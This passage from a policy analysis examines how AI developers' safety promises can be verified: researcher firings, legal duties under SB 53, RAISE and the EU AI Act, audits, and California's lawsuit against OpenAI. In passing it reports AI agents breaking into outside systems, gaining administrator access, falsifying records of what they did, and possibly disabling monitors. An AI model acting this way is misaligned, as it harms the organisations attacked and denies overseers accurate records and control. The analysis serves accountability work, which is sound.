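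The researchers call the reasons a pretext. Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says he was told, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Wang says the stated reason was that she repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so its actual objection is unclear. In their open letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three write that they spoke to outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite".

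Outsiders can't determine who is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most people outside the company who discussed the case believe the researchers. He mentions an earlier employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. But thezvi accepts that OpenAI might have good reasons it can't easily share. Employers often have legal and ethical grounds for keeping such matters private. But nobody can test an accusation that the company won't specify, and OpenAI could at least have given the three a written explanation, which they say they never received.

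The disappearing messages hurt both sides. OpenAI's policy had listed the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct since January, so the researchers had some warning. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but the setting also destroyed messages that could have cleared him. OpenAI had given him the job of working with METR, and he says he used the company's Slack as well as Signal to talk to Greenblatt. A rule against unauthorised disclosure is hard to follow when the job includes disclosing information to an outsider and nobody has written down what may be disclosed.

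The open letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its November agreement with Apollo Research lets Apollo talk freely to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. That rule is clearer, but more restrictive than the researchers seem to have wanted. METR had proposed in October that companies allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

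An approved messaging channel that keeps every message but doesn't let the company read them at will might work better. The reviewer could encrypt and store the messages, and send the company only a dated hash of each one. If the company later suspected a leak, a neutral person could decrypt the relevant messages and compare them with the hashes. Employees could then speak candidly and still have proof of what they had said.

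Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable whichever account is true, because OpenAI fired three of their colleagues without publicly explaining what they had done. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups.

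### Openness and the risk of leaks

OpenAI has reason to worry about leaks, since somebody apparently gave The Information details of an unreleased design. Showing records to more people makes leaks more likely. If each person who can read a record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that it leaks that year is about 5% if 50 people can read it and 86% if 2,000 can (1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86). The real chance per person is unknown, and varies with how valuable the record is. But a company should show its whole staff only records that it could tolerate seeing in a newspaper.

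Many compliance records meet that standard. A sign-off needs to identify the model, the tests, the date, the officer and any objections, but it doesn't have to explain how the model works or include dangerous test answers. A leak showing that a company missed a deadline or waived a rule would embarrass the company but rarely help a competitor. A company that cites security as its reason for withholding such records from staff is probably protecting its reputation.

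Disclosing an exception requires more care when it reveals a weakness that is still open. If the invented developer switches off a monitor for repairs, a notice to all staff would also reach any employee who wanted to steal the weights, and perhaps AI agents that can read internal messages. The developer could log the exception immediately, show it to the board and the security team, and release it to everyone else once the monitor is running again or after 30 days, whichever comes first. The log would prove that the developer had not made up the entry afterwards.

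Architecture is the hardest case because a promise to keep a model's reasoning readable can depend on the design details that companies guard most closely. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. Anthropic doesn't share its architectures even with METR. The engineers who build such a model may therefore be the only people who can say that the company has broken its promise. If their managers disagree, the law protects them when they take their concern to California's attorney general, but that office may have nobody who can judge whether they are right.

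## Proving compliance to regulators

A regulator can sometimes order a company to hand over evidence that employees and invited reviewers can only ask for. This power depends on whether a law covers the commitment and on what that law lets the regulator demand. Laws on frontier AI are new and differ widely in how much proof they require.

### How a promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 makes a company's own promises binding. Every large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and protects its weights. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework. The fine depends on how severe the violation was, but the state doesn't have to prove that the violation harmed anyone.

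If the invented developer had put its promise about staff use into such a framework, the sessions on the untested, compressed model would have broken the law as well as the promise. The developer could not avoid SB 53 by splitting its training in two, because the law's own threshold of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. So the developer's announcement that it had kept its promise could be a separate violation. If its managers honestly and reasonably believed the announcement, the exception would cover it, but the developer would still have broken the framework.

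The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on AI companies regardless of what they have promised. These duties apply to companies that used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office, which supervises the rules, grants a waiver. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must find another adequate way to show that it complies, such as by comparing its measures with the Code's, and it may get more requests for information.

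Older laws against deceiving the public can apply to a safety promise made anywhere, including in a blog post. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. A month later, California made a similar argument about a promise to test models securely, rather than about a product.

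### What the laws require

New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53, with faster reporting and more detailed frameworks.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations; stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Broadly as in California | Developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU |
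| What the company publishes | Its framework | A more detailed framework | Summaries where they help to reduce risk; the AI Office gets the full documents |
| What it reports | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
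| Outside evaluators | It must describe its approach | Broadly as in California | The Code expects them for each new model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" |
| What it keeps | The full text behind any redaction, for five years | Broadly as in California | Incident records, for at least five years |
| Who can inspect | No inspectors, but the attorney general can issue subpoenas and sue | An office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers; the attorney general can sue | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
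| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An incident may be reportable under one of these laws and not under another. SB 53's list covers deaths and injuries, actual catastrophes, and models that deceptively subvert their developer's controls. Google's model broke into three companies in May 2026 without hurting anyone or, as far as is known, deceiving Google, so the break-ins may not be on that list. Signatories to the EU Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the break-ins counted as one, Google would have had to report them to the AI Office by early August, about six weeks before it confirmed them publicly. The Hugging Face attack is more likely to be reportable under SB 53, because OpenAI's agents falsified some of the record of what they did.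 SB 53 exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it, but the agents were being tested on hacking.

SB 53's deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, which is reasonable but gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its models' April break-ins only when it searched its records in July. If it had never searched, the deadline would never have started. The EU Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to track serious incidents as well as report them. Signatories must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and any patterns found in monitoring.

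SB 53's quarterly summaries are the most relevant to the invented promise, because they cover the risk from models that a developer uses only internally. But the developer writes them, and California's Office of Emergency Services receives the developer's conclusions without the records behind them. The office might read that staff used only tested models and have no reason to ask for the server logs.

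The Code could also give outside evaluators more time, since it recommends that they get at least 20 business days with a model before release. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, and that SecureBio got only four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment. OpenAI may still have complied with the Code, because 20 days is a recommendation and other evaluators may have had longer. But the AI Office can ask OpenAI to explain, and unlike an evaluator, it doesn't depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future work.

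A reviewer needs logs from frontier developers, but the logging rules in Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 12 concerns automatic recording of events, and Article 19 makes providers keep those logs for at least six months. A company that trains a frontier model would fall under these articles only if it also provided a high-risk system.

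The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for SB 53's stricter duties, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. Suppose a false statement lets such a developer release a model early and earn an extra $5 million, and the state has a 20% chance of finding out. The fine would have to exceed $25 million to make the lie unprofitable on average.

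The total could be much larger if each act counts separately. The invented developer's staff held 3,500 unauthorised sessions on the compressed model. The maximum would be $1 million if a court treated them all as one violation, and $3.5 billion if it treated each session as a violation. A court would probably choose something in between, but the developer can't know the amount in advance. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover is more predictable. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, it is $600 million.

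### Audits required by law

NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required outside evaluation, and described the AI Act's provision as a recommendation. Illinois' SB 315 goes further and provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Under such a duty, a company can't decide whether it is reviewed, which is a large improvement on companies' promises to commission their own reviews. But an audit can range from a few weeks with the company's paperwork to years of full access, so its value depends largely on the level of assurance the auditors must reach.

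Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Evaluators also get little time, which adds to the companies' power. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outsiders often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

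Finding enough auditors may be difficult. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for laws on independent verification, counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. If several states required yearly audits before the field had grown, companies might end up with auditors who know how to write reports but not how to interpret training logs.

Two California bills deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would encourage companies to seek review voluntarily, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would have to withdraw the designation of organisations that certify carelessly. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.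 This would help companies and regulators find auditors and learn of past complaints, though being listed would be little evidence that an auditor is competent.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

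The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, so no agency can demand evidence under it or fine a company for ignoring it. The pledge on outside assessment also gives companies wide discretion. A company could hire a friendly consultant for a week, show her one system and keep the result private without clearly breaking the pledge.

Parts of the accord could still become enforceable indirectly. If a company copied its pledge to appoint an auditor into its SB 53 framework, California could fine it for not appointing one. If a company told the public that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards when none had, a state could sue it for deceiving people. Both cases require a definite statement from the company, which the accord doesn't oblige it to make.

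The same week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a subpoena to OpenAI, one day after reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's office opened its investigation in September, after the Hugging Face attack. On 16 November it sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", which means that the state believes them but has not yet proved them, and no court has tested them.

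The state's central allegation is that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it had robust monitoring and that its test environments were strong enough to keep its models from breaking out, but failed to follow its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The state also alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and it calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

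The complaint also criticises OpenAI for deliberately leaving out or removing safeguards while it trains and tests models. This is less damning than it sounds, because evaluators often need a version without safeguards to find out what a model can do, and the EU Code lists such versions among the things they may need. The important question is whether OpenAI's test environment and monitoring were good enough for a model without safeguards. To answer it, a regulator would need records of who approved the tests, what the monitors reported in the preceding weeks, and who read the reports.

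The state makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state applies this law to both the allegedly misleading statements and the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The second claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so California could in principle bring it against a developer that had never said anything about safety.

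Bonta's office and OpenAI also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". It says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The messages described selected incidents only in general terms.

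OpenAI denies stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) reports that the company says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has identified no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found. According to the Associated Press, he also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising misbehaviour by agents.

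Both accounts could be partly true. The attorney general's staff could learn a lot from several briefings, but they can't check a briefing the way they could check a log. The independent reports are better evidence, though they don't cover whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Other labs have the same problem, which may affect what level of care was reasonable but doesn't show whether OpenAI's statements were accurate.

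Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to order changes, including monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and restore money or property gained through unfair competition. It is seeking penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 or so times that OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents counted once against both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts can also count violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement, which could make the total far higher because OpenAI's audience is so large.

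The evidence may be more useful than the money to outsiders who want proof. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautions that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Even a settlement with strict monitoring could leave the public knowing little more than it does now.

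The FTC is investigating the whole industry, but Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. Fifteen states besides California have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, which matters because even a successful lawsuit can't recover deleted logs. California has an advantage as OpenAI's home state, and an order there could also influence OpenAI's competitors.

Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter the following Sunday, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". That was the latest public step found, and news coverage up to early December showed no ruling or settlement.

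### What a regulator needs beyond published documents

The subpoena dispute shows why a regulator needs original records. A blog post contains only what the company chose to write, and even a signed record may be false, incomplete or deleted. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), which presents a design for signed records of AI agents' software work, acknowledges these limits.

A regulator therefore needs the power to demand the full, serially numbered register of incidents and the records behind any entry she picks. A law could also copy a feature of Kainan and Hershman's design, which blocks software from going into production unless the record of how agents made it is present and passes the checks. Their paper describes the design but doesn't report how well it works in practice. Under a similar legal rule, a developer that couldn't produce the sign-off for a model would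 be treated as not having one, so it would gain nothing by losing it.

Redaction is less of an obstacle if the company has hashed its records in small pieces. Suppose a developer writes an eight-paragraph incident report. It hashes each paragraph together with a different random number, combines the eight hashes in a tree, and sends the root hash to the regulator that day. Months later, it gives her five of the paragraphs with their random numbers, and only the hashes of the three it has redacted. She hashes the five, combines all eight hashes, and checks the result against the root hash. If they match, she knows that the five paragraphs are unchanged and that exactly three are missing. If a court later orders the release of those three, the developer can't rewrite them first without her detecting it.

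A regulator can make little use of records it can't understand. METR testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts that tell the models how to behave (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A lawyer who reads that tests have "constant oversight" might assume that a person is watching, while an engineer would ask how often the monitoring model raises an alarm, what it misses and whether the tested agents can switch it off. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A state that can't hire enough engineers could also appoint outside experts, though it would be choosing from the same few dozen organisations that the companies use.

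Companies will resist handing over originals unless the regulator can protect them. SB 53 allows redactions in published documents for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but the company must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. A redaction that makes sense in a public document is much harder to defend in a copy for an attorney general who is legally bound to keep it confidential. Government offices can be hacked, so the most sensitive material, such as weights and dangerous test answers, needs more protection than a promise of confidentiality. A regulator can usually inspect this material at the company and take away only hashes and notes.

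Penalties for false statements matter most when the regulator can't check what a developer says. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, up to the same 3% limit as for other violations. Lying to the regulator is therefore as risky as the violation the lie conceals. If lying carried a smaller fine than confessing, a developer that had broken a commitment would have little reason to confess.

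A regulator can also have a stake in the outcome, like a reviewer the company pays. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to budget projections. California sued OpenAI anyway, which is a good sign. But it might be slower to seek an order stopping a company's training runs, so it helps that other states, the FTC and the EU can investigate too.

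### Whether legal duties make promises vaguer

A serious objection to these laws is that they punish companies for being specific. Under SB 53, a precise promise creates a much greater risk of fines than a vague one. The invented developer's lawyers could replace its promise with a statement that it "aims to complete appropriate testing before significant internal use", which none of the 3,500 sessions would clearly break. They might also remove the space for dissent from the sign-off form, because a tester's written objection would be useful evidence against the company.

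The case against OpenAI makes this fear more reasonable, because the state quotes OpenAI's assurances as broken promises and relies on an incident count that OpenAI supplied.

There is some evidence that companies already write legal documents this way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for the California and EU laws, applies its risk process to internally deployed models only "in some cases". The laws may add to the problem, but vagueness was common before them. The passage that OpenAI called ambiguous when it released GPT-5.3-Codex comes from a framework it published in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause nearly two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons and had loosened the pledge before then.

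Lawmakers can set minimum requirements so that companies gain less from vague wording. The RAISE Act requires more detail than SB 53. On security, SB 53 lets a company describe its own practices and then binds it to them, while the EU Code requires signatories to protect their models at least against non-state outsiders and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy its own weights out. To set a minimum, however, lawmakers have to know in advance what to require, and fixed lists can become outdated quickly in this field.

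A law can also make it easier to see when a company weakens the wording of its commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Customers, insurers and employees can then compare the two versions. The comparison doesn't help if the framework was vague from the start.

A law can require a company to keep test results, access logs and incident reports, and can let regulators count missing ones against it, but it can't make people write down objections they would rather raise in conversation. Smaller penalties for violations that a company reports itself would help, provided the reduction isn't so large that companies break the rules on purpose and then report themselves. Regulators could also agree not to treat a recorded objection as proof of wrongdoing, since a company where nobody ever objects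 is probably not safer.

Vague promises also carry a legal risk. California is suing OpenAI over broad assurances about monitoring and secure testing, and almost any serious escape can make such assurances look false. It would be much harder to sue a company that had promised to review every alert within an hour and had a complete, timestamped log showing that it did. A company that promises nothing will want good records too, because it can still be sued for nuisance, which doesn't require a broken promise.
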